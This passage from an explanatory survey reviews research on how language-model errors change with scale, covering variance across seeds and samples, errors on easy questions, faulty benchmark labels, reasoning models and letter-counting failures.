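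Averaged over MNLI, squared bias fell from 0.203 for BERT-Mini to 0.111 for BERT-Large, while variance barely changed, from 0.053 to 0.050. Variance therefore grew from 21% of the error to 31%. Fine-tuning seeds caused most of the variance, and their contribution rose with model size while the contribution of pretraining seeds fell. More than two thirds of BERT-Large's error was still squared bias, which is consistent across seeds, so most of its failures would remain after retraining with a new seed.

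Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply a similar split to models that write their answers. Such models usually choose each token at random according to its computed probability, so a single trained model can give different answers to the same question. The team collected at least 30 answers per question and defined error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

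error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means all its mistakes are inconsistent.

To study size, Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, grouping questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group and improved fastest on the hardest questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, where bias fell faster than variance, though the researchers call this last trend noisy. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

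Improvement alone may explain part of this pattern. In the formula for BERT, the variance share of the error on a single example equals a, so it rises whenever models go from always failing an example to sometimes getting it right. Larger models often make that change on hard questions. On easy questions, they may have stopped making occasional mistakes, so the remaining errors are on questions they always get wrong, including any with faulty labels. Hägele and colleagues use a different formula, based on answer probabilities, for their main results, but they report the same overall pattern with other formulas.

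When the team averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. A developer could therefore fix many of the inconsistent errors by averaging answers, but a low-scoring region where the model is consistently wrong would remain.

### Looking for the same effect in generative models

A direct replication would need many pretraining runs at each of several sizes, which is expensive for generative models. The nearest equivalent is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a set of models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was generally stable across seeds, but individual answers varied. Agreement between seeds, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, settled at about 0.5. At that level, on a test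 with four equally common answers, two models of the same size would disagree on more than a third of the questions. Van der Wal and colleagues did not calculate a decaying fraction, but someone could do so at these small sizes using the models they released.

Randomly sampling answers adds more noise. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that small models match or beat larger ones on certain benchmarks with some sampling seeds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. When models answer the same questions, prediction noise is usually larger, so averaging repeated answers helps a great deal. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem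 and averaging repeated answers lowers this to 2–4 points.

Several researchers have compared successive versions of a model in this way, though not different sizes. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, had four models answer 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ten times each:

| Update | Accuracy | Questions that improved | Questions that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% to 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% |
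| Qwen 2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B | 44.9% to 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% |

These shares are probably too high. Cacioli uses one cut-off for all questions, and for Llama a change of two answers in ten exceeds it. If both versions get a question right half the time, a change of that size happens by chance about half the time. He also shuffled the version labels, and the number of Qwen questions that got worse was not above the range expected from this shuffling. But swapping the labels on a question reverses a real change without removing it, so that result does not show that the declines were noise. The largest changes are better evidence, because the median shift among the Qwen questions that changed was nine answers in ten, far more than sampling noise would produce.

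*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compares versions of commercial models using 50 trials per question and finds reliable changes in 457 of 2,700 comparisons (17%). With one trial per model, the same statistical procedure detects none of them.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example in which a teacher holds 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. Qwen 2.5 correctly calculated $7,425 for the week, while Qwen3 gave $2,925, the total for only 13 classes. Qwen3 seems to have counted only one weekday and Saturday.

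Sheng and Lu also tested whether the old model had been unsure of the answers lost in an update. On MMLU-Pro, across five updates within model families, the old model was less confident in a randomly chosen lost answer than in a randomly chosen kept one 74% to 84% of the time. On HumanEval the range was 44% to 64%, close to the 50% expected by chance, although each update lost only 10 to 17 answers there. No other signal worked across all tasks and updates either. Zhong and colleagues similarly failed to find a pattern, but new versions also differ from old ones in training data and post-training, so the lost answers are weak evidence about the effect of size.

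One possible cause of such losses is that training trades some examples against others. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, tracked the loss on individual tokens while training models of 14 million to 472 million parameters. They measured how much the gains and losses cancel:

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓ| / Σ |Δℓ|

Here Δℓ is the change in one token's loss. D is 0 if every token improves and 1 if gains and losses cancel completely. Early in training, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, at which point 95% of the movement in token losses cancelled out in the average. Larger models reached a lower loss before this slowdown and improved faster after it. The mechanism could explain why training runs of the same model size succeed on different examples, but it does not by itself explain why larger models would fail on examples that smaller ones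 reliably get right.

### Failures that appear only after many samples

Repeated sampling also changes which prompts count as failures. Suppose a model fails on a prompt with probability p each time. The chance of seeing no failure in N independent responses is

(1 − p)^N

If the failure rate is 1%, there is a 95% chance that five responses will all look fine, but only a 22% chance that 150 will. Five good responses in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

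Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested this on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. They sampled each prompt 5 times and then, in a separate run, 150 times:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 samples | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 samples | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe response, 5 samples | 771 | 84 |
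| Prompts with an unsafe response, 150 samples | 1,554 | 290 |

The average hardly changed, but the number of prompts seen to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. A comparison of two model sizes could therefore be misleading if one model had more samples per prompt. A larger model that shows no failures in a region after a few samples may still fail there, but less often. The experiment does not show how hidden failures change with size, because the two models come from different developers.

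Some of the hidden failures may be mistakes by the automated judge, since one false alarm in 150 responses is enough for a prompt to count as failing. A human rater checked 200 responses and thought about a fifth of the ones the judge had flagged were safe.

The hidden failures were unevenly distributed. Broadwater and Broadwater used the first five samples to train a model that ranked the prompts with no observed failures by risk. For Qwen, 40.8% of the top tenth later failed, compared with 16.0% of all such prompts. Ranking the prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked almost as well. Failures that a short test misses therefore tend to occur on prompts similar to those where it finds failures, so researchers can test similar prompts to check whether a larger model has really stopped failing in a low-scoring region.

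## Easy questions across the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families

Zhong and colleagues found no common feature in the examples that larger BERT models got wrong. Difficulty is a feature that researchers can measure, and people tend to assume that a model that solves hard problems will also solve easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this assumption on 32 models from 2020 to 2023. Newer and larger models gave more correct answers, but gained mostly on questions of medium and high difficulty and kept making errors on easy ones.

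### Five tasks on a scale of human difficulty

The study covers ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific collaboration. The sizes that developers have published range from 350 million to 176 billion parameters. Each model did five kinds of task: adding two numbers, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another ("locality"), answering multiple-choice science questions, and editing or reformatting text ("transforms").

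The team surveyed people about what they find hard, chose the difficulty measure for each task that best fitted the answers, and converted each measure to a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 40 means that people expect the average person to fail 40% of the time. The last column shows the easiest example in the paper for each task.

| Task | Questions | Measure of difficulty | Easiest printed example, with its score |
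|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 (35) |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Number of letters | "efe" (18) |
| Locality | 2,341 | How little known the city is | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto (92) |
| Science | 1,544 | Human ratings | What light does when it shines through a diamond (37) |
| Transforms | 730 | Length of the text and amount of editing | Extract the domain from an email address (39) |

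"Easy" therefore means different things in different tasks. A question about Toronto scores 92 and one about Altea, a small Spanish town, scores 93, so the locality task probably has hardly any questions that most people would find easy. Errors on its easiest questions are weaker evidence of a problem than failures to extract a domain from an email address.

The team asked every model each question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. A program sorted them into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers include refusals and any other text that does not answer the question.

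### Gains on hard questions, errors on easy ones

Accuracy fell as questions became more difficult for humans, and the correlation was high in every case except BLOOM on addition. Difficulty for humans is therefore a useful guide to where these models fail. But accuracy on the easiest questions was often far from perfect. No LLaMA model reached 60% at the lowest difficulty level, with science scores corrected for guessing. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect from the easiest questions up to medium difficulty.

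Each difficulty level contains a thirtieth of a task's questions, only about 24 for transforms, so small differences between models at the easy end could be noise. A steady error rate could mean that models of every size fail the same easy questions or that they fail different ones. Only failures on the same questions would be persistent in the sense of the Llama 2 maps. The team published all the responses, so other researchers could check which is the case.

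Some of the errors also depend on the question's wording. The paper's introduction describes a model that fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds with "3913 + 92 =". Models without post-training, which the team calls raw, could solve some easy questions only in carefully chosen wordings. A model that always succeeds with nine wordings and always fails with six scores 60%, even though it can do the task. Post-trained models were more consistent across wordings but still had pockets of variation at all levels of difficulty.

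The team also calculated each model's difficulty concordance, which is highest if the model gets everything right up to some difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Concordance did not improve with size or post-training. However, low concordance does not always mean a model is less useful. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly at every difficulty has very low concordance, yet most users would prefer it to one that answers all of the easier half correctly and none of the rest. Accuracy at the lowest difficulty level is more direct evidence of failure on easy questions.

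### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

Larger models can give more correct answers and more wrong ones at the same time, if they leave fewer questions unanswered. Suppose a small model gives 10 correct answers to 100 questions, 30 wrong answers and 60 non-answers, while a larger one gives 40, 50 and 10. Zhou and colleagues measure the change by the share of failures that are wrong answers:

i / (a + i)

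i is the number of incorrect answers and a is the number of avoidant ones. In the example, the share rises from 33% to 83%.

To find out whether scale or post-training causes this, the team compared raw and post-trained versions of BLOOM in six sizes and Llama 2 in three. The two versions at each size share the same pretraining, so a difference between them reflects post-training. Differences between raw models of different sizes reflect scale. For the largest BLOOM pair, a difference could also partly reflect how the models were run, because the team compressed the post-trained model to fit it on their hardware and ran the raw one through an online service.

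Post-trained models avoided far fewer questions than raw models and gave far more wrong answers. Among raw models, wrong answers became considerably more common with scale, as did correct answers. Scale and post-training combined in the GPT family, where avoidance fell sharply from the smallest GPT-3 model to the later post-trained versions and almost disappeared with GPT-4.

Post-training reduced avoidance mostly by removing replies that did not address the question, rather than cautious ones. A raw model continues a text, so it may respond to a question with another question or with something unrelated, which Zhou and colleagues count as avoidance. Post-training teaches the model to reply in the expected form. They add that it has usually penalised hedging, which would make a model less likely to say that it does not know. Post-trained models did say so more often than raw ones, but this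 increase was much smaller than the drop in other non-answers. Most models did not avoid more questions as difficulty rose.

The change matters to users because a plausible wrong answer is harder to recognise than gibberish. In a second survey, the team asked people to judge the models' answers. The only questions on which participants rarely accepted wrong answers were easy additions and a somewhat wider range of anagrams, which take little effort to check.

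For most of the raw models, the larger models in a family had little or no more training data than the smaller ones, so differences between them are harder to attribute to data. The three Llama 2 models shared the same data, the four original GPT-3 models each trained on 300 billion tokens, and the BLOOM models trained on 350 to 366 billion. Only the first LLaMA generation has a sizeable gap, with 1 trillion tokens for the two smaller models and 1.4 trillion for the two larger ones. Training data is a much bigger problem for comparisons between generations. OpenAI has not published the size or training data of GPT-4, so its lack of progress on easy questions is weak evidence about the effect of parameters.

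### Human difficulty and model difficulty

A question that is easy for people may be hard for a language model. For example, a short anagram can be difficult for a model because a token often covers several letters, while people see each letter separately. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), a collection of expert reactions to the study, Andreas Kaltenbrunner objects that anagrams, additions and geography are particularly difficult for language models, and doubts that many people use models for them.

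The high correlations in the study show that human difficulty is relevant, but it leaves a lot unexplained. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam and the error rates of hundreds of thousands of students on them. The students' error rates explained 27% of the variation between problems in the models' average accuracy when the models answered immediately, and 18% when they reasoned first. The difficulty the examiners assigned through their marking scheme explained only 15% and 5%, respectively.

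In some tasks, difficulty for humans does not predict difficulty for models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of models that grade children's short answers, found no reliable relationship between how well human graders agreed on a question and how well models agreed with the humans. Models' own difficulty ratings may not be a good guide either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam from 1 to 10. The ratings identified the very hardest tasks, but were barely related to the models' success on the rest.

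Researchers can avoid much of the problem by comparing questions in pairs. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConsisEval, a benchmark that pairs each easy question with a strictly harder one. A model's consistency score is the probability that it solves the easy question given that it can solve the hard one. GPT-4 had the highest score, 92.2%, which means it would still fail about one in thirteen of the easy questions whose harder partners it could solve. Its errors included misreading the question and being distracted by irrelevant information. This supports the finding that errors on easy questions are not just a product of the human difficulty scale. But more capable models were usually more consistent, a more favourable trend than in the 2024 study of the three families.

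Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may fail on easy questions because larger training collections contain more difficult material, which could dominate the loss at the expense of simple examples. In the ConsisEval paper, Yang and colleagues found that hard examples made models more consistent, both in fine-tuning and as demonstrations in the prompt. Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, but the result is still evidence against the idea that difficult material generally harms performance on easy questions.

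Human difficulty is still the right scale for predicting where people will trust a model, because users decide whether to hand over a task partly by how easy it looks. The way a model divides words into tokens can explain why it misses a five-letter anagram, but the user still gets a wrong answer on a task they expected the model to get right.

### Models that reason before answering

None of the 32 models had a separate reasoning stage, and the team excluded models that use external tools. A model that can run code could do the additions exactly and check the letters of an anagram, so tools would remove many errors in those two tasks, though they would help less when a model misunderstands a science question.

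The main complaint among experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain was that the paper left out reasoning models. *Nature* had received the manuscript in June 2023, and OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, two weeks before the paper appeared. Pablo Haya Coll tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview and saw a significant improvement on the problems that GPT-4 had failed.

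Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues posted their own informal tests of o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In these tests, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy", which needs a third m, instead of "yummy". Llama 3.1 405B also missed "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, the o1 models reasoned for more than a minute and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The examples show that newer models still made errors of this kind, but the team selected them and gave no error rates. Haya Coll's trial has the same limitation, so the two accounts are compatible, since o1-preview may have made far fewer easy errors than GPT-4 and still made some.

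Park and colleagues provide rates for later models. Without reasoning, most models solved fewer than 10% of the Korean exam problems. Their results for one family show the effects of size and reasoning:

| Model | Answers immediately | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 6.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 6.5% | 61.7% |

Quadrupling the parameters changed the overall score only when the models reasoned. On the 23 problems that at least 93% of students got wrong, the 32-billion-parameter model solved none without reasoning. Its reasoning version solved six and the smaller model's reasoning version solved nine, but with so few problems that difference could easily be chance.

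Reasoning also introduced some errors, though it fixed far more. Among the 204 problems that fewer than 60% of students missed, the larger Qwen model solved 11 when it answered immediately but failed them when it reasoned. Park and colleagues describe this rate, 5.4%, as modest. But the version that answered immediately scored only 6.5%, or about 22 problems in the whole test, so the reasoning version failed roughly half of the problems the other version solved. The two versions have different weights, so additional training may account for some of the losses.

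The strongest models missed few problems, easy or hard. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4% with its high reasoning setting, missing about two of the 339 problems. The exam problems are public, so models may have seen them in training, but Park and colleagues found no sign that models did better on problems from before their training cut-off. Errors on easy problems were not permanent on this test, though models from 2025 and 2026 still miss some simple problems elsewhere.

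### Ability curves and model size

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes several members of the original one, replaces the single difficulty score with 18 separate ones. These measure, for example, how much logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science a question requires, each on a scale from 0 to 5 or above. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample.

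To measure a model's ability on one scale, the team plots its success rate at each level of demand. A question counts at level 3 of logical reasoning only if none of its other demands exceeds 3, so the model is less likely to fail for another reason, such as a lack of knowledge. The team then fits a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates, and the model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding many more level-5 questions to the test would lower its average score but leave its ability about the same.

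The curve also helps to explain why larger models gain mostly on harder questions. In a simple version, a model with ability A succeeds at demand level d with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − A))

If A rises from 3 to 4, success at level 1 rises from 88% to 95%, and success at level 3.5 rises from 38% to 62%. A model that already does well on easy questions has little left to gain there. Steady improvement would therefore produce part of the shift towards harder questions in the 2024 study. It does not explain why the LLaMA models' accuracy on easy questions levelled off as low as it did.

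The 2025 paper gives the overall accuracy of two model families in several sizes. The DeepSeek models are Qwen models trained to reason using outputs from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

| Llama 3 | Accuracy | DeepSeek-R1 distilled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 21.6% | 1.5B | 35.3% |
| 3B | 37.8% | 7B | 55.5% |
| 11B | 46.3% | 14B | 69.8% |
| 90B | 64.5% | 32B | 74.8% |
| 405B | 68.3% | – | – |

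The largest Llama model has four and a half times as many parameters as the next largest but scores less than four points higher. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) report that ability scores also rose only marginally between the two largest models in each family, so very hard questions or faulty answers may not fully explain the small gain. Knowledge depended mostly on size. Reasoning models did better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information, even at 7 billion parameters. They could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, while the Llama models were limited to 2,000, which probably widened the gap.

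The ratings predict individual results fairly well. For each model, the team trained a separate program to estimate the model's chance of success on a question from the question's rated demands. On average, the program gave a higher chance to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure 84% of the time, and 75% of the time on benchmarks left out of its training. So several human-readable scales together can predict much of what a model will get wrong, even though no single scale may suit every task.

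The curves are less suited to finding failures on easy questions. They can only fall as demand rises, so they would hide a drop in accuracy on the easiest questions, and no question has zero demand on every scale. Some weak models' curves start well below 100%, which the team attributes to the models not understanding what the question asks for. Even a capable model can fail on questions that seem well within its abilities. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning, while a typical question in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, demands only 2 in quantitative reasoning and 1 in logical reasoning. The model still got 9.5% of GSM8K wrong, although faulty labels may account for some of those errors.

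## Elementary problems with the faulty labels removed

Once models score about 95% on an easy benchmark, many researchers consider it solved and blame the remaining errors on the benchmark. Wrong labels could also make failures seem to persist as models grow. Suppose 5% of a test's labels are wrong and a model loses a point on each. A small model that really misses 10% of questions will appear to miss 14.5%, and a large one that really misses 1% will appear to miss about 6%. The large model will appear to make about two fifths as many errors as the small one, when it really makes a tenth as many.

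### Cleaning fifteen benchmarks

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues checked this explanation in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), using samples from fifteen benchmarks that cover mathematics, logic, table reading, reading comprehension, common sense and image questions. They call the cleaned versions platinum benchmarks, because a reliable model should be able to score 100% on them.

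The team gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one of them missed. They corrected wrong answers in the key. For example, a problem in SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic stories, mentions 14 bags of cookies and asks for the number of bags, but the key listed 2. They removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, such as a GSM8K problem that begins with ten cattle stalls and later has twenty.

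| Benchmark | Questions sampled | Removed | Relabelled | Share of models' original errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| TabFact (checking claims against tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 250 | 41 | 6 | 77% |
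| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |

The sceptics were therefore right about most of the errors on SVAMP and about half of those on GSM8K, but wrong about high-school mathematics and Winograd. The paper's text gives the share of faulty questions in GSM8K as 5%, but 26 of the 300 questions were removed, which is almost 9%.

A faulty question stays in the cleaned set if every model happened to give the answer in the key. It would not lower those models' scores, but it could lower the score of a later model that interprets the question differently. The team's judgements seem careful. Their set shares 100 mathematics questions with MMLU-Redux, for which 14 experts rechecked part of MMLU, and the two sets of labels differ on only one.

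Some of the remaining errors are debatable. In one GSM8K problem, a company pays $600 a month and gives employees who have stayed five years an annual raise of 10% of their initial salary. Sylvie has just completed her fifth year, and the task is to find her annual salary after three more years. Three raises bring her salary to $9,360. Six models answered $10,080, which includes a fourth raise for completing the fifth year, and the wording arguably allows that.

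Hard benchmarks have faulty questions too. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites the research group Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath, its own collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch found errors in 42% of the 350 problems, revised 135 and removed 12.

### The errors that remained

The table shows how many errors ten of the 24 tested models made on five of the cleaned benchmarks, with the number of questions in brackets. The last column averages the error rates over five kinds of text task, including benchmarks not shown.

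| Model | SVAMP (273) | GSM8K (274) | High-school maths (268) | Object counting (191) | Winograd (195) | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high effort | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 1 | 3 | 21 | 0 | 3 | 1.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1.64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 2 | 28 | 1 | 8 | 1.91% |
| GPT-4o (August) | 7 | 4 | 22 | 0 | 10 | 2.40% |
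| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 16 | 2.85% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 3.18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 22 | 3.55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 | 7 | 39 | 2 | 17 | 4.02% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 6 | 24 | 14 | 27 | 6.88% |

Every model still made some real errors. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets doing so because "it got full of ink", and most models took "it" to be the pen instead of the coffee. In an object-counting question, o1-preview listed ten quantities that add up to 15 and gave the total as 14.

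The claim in the paper's introduction that no model gets a perfect score on most of the tasks is too strong, because the paper's own results show at least one model with a perfect score on ten of the fifteen benchmarks. Even a perfect score doesn't prove perfect reliability, since zero errors in 273 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.1%.

Llama 3.1 provides the best comparison of sizes. Across all 2,752 text questions, the 70-billion-parameter model made 108 errors and the 405-billion-parameter model made 58. Both models got some of the same questions wrong. In one, Christina has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2, so the 12 bags she needs cost $24. Both models answered $18, the result of reducing the number of guests by a quarter twice. Both also misread a sentence about carrying a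 newspaper over a backpack "to keep it dry", taking "it" to be the newspaper. These failures persist across the two sizes on identical prompts, though each could be bad luck in a single response.

In Vendrow and colleagues' Llama results, nearly six times as many parameters almost halved the errors. This is more encouraging than their conclusion that further scaling does not seem to close the gap between what models can do and what they do reliably. Training a model to reason also roughly halved the errors, without any increase in size. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, and R1 made 29 errors compared with V3's 59. Most of the improvement was in high-school mathematics, object counting and Winograd.

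But reasoning did not help on every benchmark. SQuAD2.0 includes questions that the passage does not answer, and o3-mini made 35 errors on its 164 questions, compared with 9 for GPT-4o. One question asks what digging a foundation prevents damage to. According to the passage, marking the utility lines before digging prevents damage to them, so the question has no answer. Many models, including o3-mini, answered "utility lines".

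### Second events and extra buses

Vendrow and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found two kinds of question that repeatedly caused errors. The first came from a DROP passage in which the Russians blockade Azov and a peace treaty follows. The question is "What happened second: Russians blocked Azov or Treaty of Constantinople?" Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly reasoned that the blockade came first, but then gave the blockade as its answer.

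To test whether this was a habit, the team had GPT-4o write 50 historical passages and choose two events from each. They asked models which event happened later, once with the events in each order, so a model that always picked the first event mentioned would score 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small were wrong more than 85% of the time because they almost always chose the earlier event. Many other models were wrong at least 25% of the time, while the median error rate on DROP as a whole was under 3%.

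If the question asked what happened first, the same habit would produce the right answer, so a benchmark made up mostly of questions about first events would miss the problem. The team leaves the cause open, but the written reasoning suggests that the models understood the passage and went wrong when they selected an answer. During training, the models may have seen many more questions about which event came first.

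The other pattern appeared in the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A school has 67 classrooms of 66 students, each bus has 6 seats, and the question is how many buses the school needs. The model correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737. It then added a bus, reasoning that a fraction of a bus is impossible, although 737 is a whole number.

The error was more common when the answer had few divisors. Vendrow and colleagues generated similar problems with a single division and found that the model wrongly rounded up 20% of the time when the answer was prime. For example, 91 people in buses with seven seats need 13 buses, and 84 people need 12. The wording is identical, but the model is more likely to make the error on the first problem because 13 is prime. The researchers do not explain why. Perhaps the model had seen many bus problems with a remainder, where rounding up is correct, and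 a prime number looks more like the result of uneven division.

Model size alone does not explain either pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the first as badly as the lighter Gemini 1.5 Flash, while some other models did not show it. Larger models do tend to be less sensitive to wording in general. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) tested 34 models on reworded mathematics problems and found that accuracy fell by 9–11% for smaller models, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were comparatively stable.

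### Letters hidden inside tokens

The best-known simple failure is miscounting the r's in "strawberry". A program can compute the answers to such questions, so faulty labels are not an issue. The usual explanation is tokenization, as with short anagrams, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) also gives this explanation.

Tokens make the task harder but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of times a letter occurs in a word is the sum of its occurrences in the word's tokens:

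count(r, word) = Σ count(r, token)

If the tokens are "straw" and "berry", the count of r's is 1 + 2 = 3. A model could store the letter counts of every token in its vocabulary and add them up. But it has to learn those counts from text that rarely spells words out, and adding parameters does not add spelling information to the text.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, looked for information about the letters in words inside 16 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property such as a word's last letter from the model's internal activations, and tested them on new words. Even when a sentence only mentioned a word, the probes could partly recover its first letter, last letter and most frequent letter. This signal did not reliably get stronger with model size. When the prompt was a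 question about the word's spelling, a second signal appeared just before the model's answer. That signal got stronger with model size, but only in the later layers.

Larger models therefore seem to improve more at using stored spelling information than at storing it. The evidence on storage is inconclusive, because the correlation with model size for the last letter was 0.47, which could be a real effect that 16 models are too few to confirm. Acharya and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the spelling information in token embeddings improved with size.

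Size has a similarly uneven effect in tests of the models' answers. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) asked seven models to count or locate a given letter in a word. Mistral 7B counted correctly 72% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B only 62%, while Llama 3.1 405B reached 81%. Finding the position of a letter's last occurrence was much harder, and the three models scored 16%, 21% and 41%.

Tokenization explained little of the counting errors in this test. Counting accuracy was almost unrelated to the number of tokens in the word (average correlation −0.05) and more closely related to how many times the letter occurred (−0.31). When models had to locate a letter, the length of the token that contained it mattered more.

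Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, found that tokenization mattered more when models counted all the characters in a string. They compared English words with random strings of the same lengths, which split into shorter tokens. Most comparisons across their tasks showed no significant difference, but in 23 of the 25 that did, the models did better on the random strings. Familiar words can therefore be harder for models to inspect than random strings, because each token contains more letters.

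Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on this character count rose from 70% at 2 billion parameters to 88% at 9 billion and 96% at 27 billion. The same increase in size did not help with a harder task, in which the model had to copy the characters between two numbered positions in a text of several hundred words. The 9- and 27-billion-parameter models both succeeded 0.5% of the time. Even the best model in the study, GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before answering, succeeded 6.75% of the time.

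Other counting errors are unrelated to tokens. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, studied models that miscounted how often a word was repeated in a list. Probes could recover the correct count from nearly every layer, but a component close to the output overwrote it with a fixed wrong number. The overwriting happened at about the same relative depth in Llama and Qwen models from 1 to 7 billion parameters.

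Models that reason step by step get around the token problem by writing the letters out, so that each becomes a separate token. *SubTokenTest* (2026) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 largely overcame the problem this way, often using tens or hundreds of times as many tokens as models that answered directly. OpenAI's o4-mini became sharply less accurate when its reasoning budget was reduced, because it still had the underlying weakness and needed extra computation each time to work around it.

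### What newer models still get wrong

Leading models now answer the direct question about "strawberry" correctly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents evidence that developers trained recent models on this particular question, so targeted training probably explains part of the improvement. In November 2025, ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still made errors on slight variations of the question, including ones with misspelled or made-up words. The authors searched for such failures deliberately and give no error rates.

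Reasoning has removed many other simple failures, but they return when it is switched off. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), when GPT-5.2 had to answer immediately, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing on tasks such as finding the majority in a long list. It was nearly perfect with even the lowest reasoning effort. The number of reasoning tokens grew in proportion to the length of the problem.

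*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) measures a model's zero-error horizon, the largest n for which it solves every problem up to size n. When GPT-5.2 had to answer with only the result, it correctly multiplied all pairs of numbers up to 126 but gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. It also wrongly answered that 11000 contains an odd number of ones. With reasoning, the thinking version in OpenAI's web interface still often judged a short string of unbalanced brackets to be balanced.

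Sato's results for the older Qwen2.5 family show how size affects such errors:

| Parameters | Accuracy on products up to 99 × 99 | Zero-error horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 55.0% | 0 |
| 1.5B | 75.9% | 20 |
| 3B | 79.3% | 15 |
| 7B | 93.2% | 22 |
| 14B | 97.1% | 26 |
| 32B | 98.6% | 33 |
| 72B | 98.6% | 42 |

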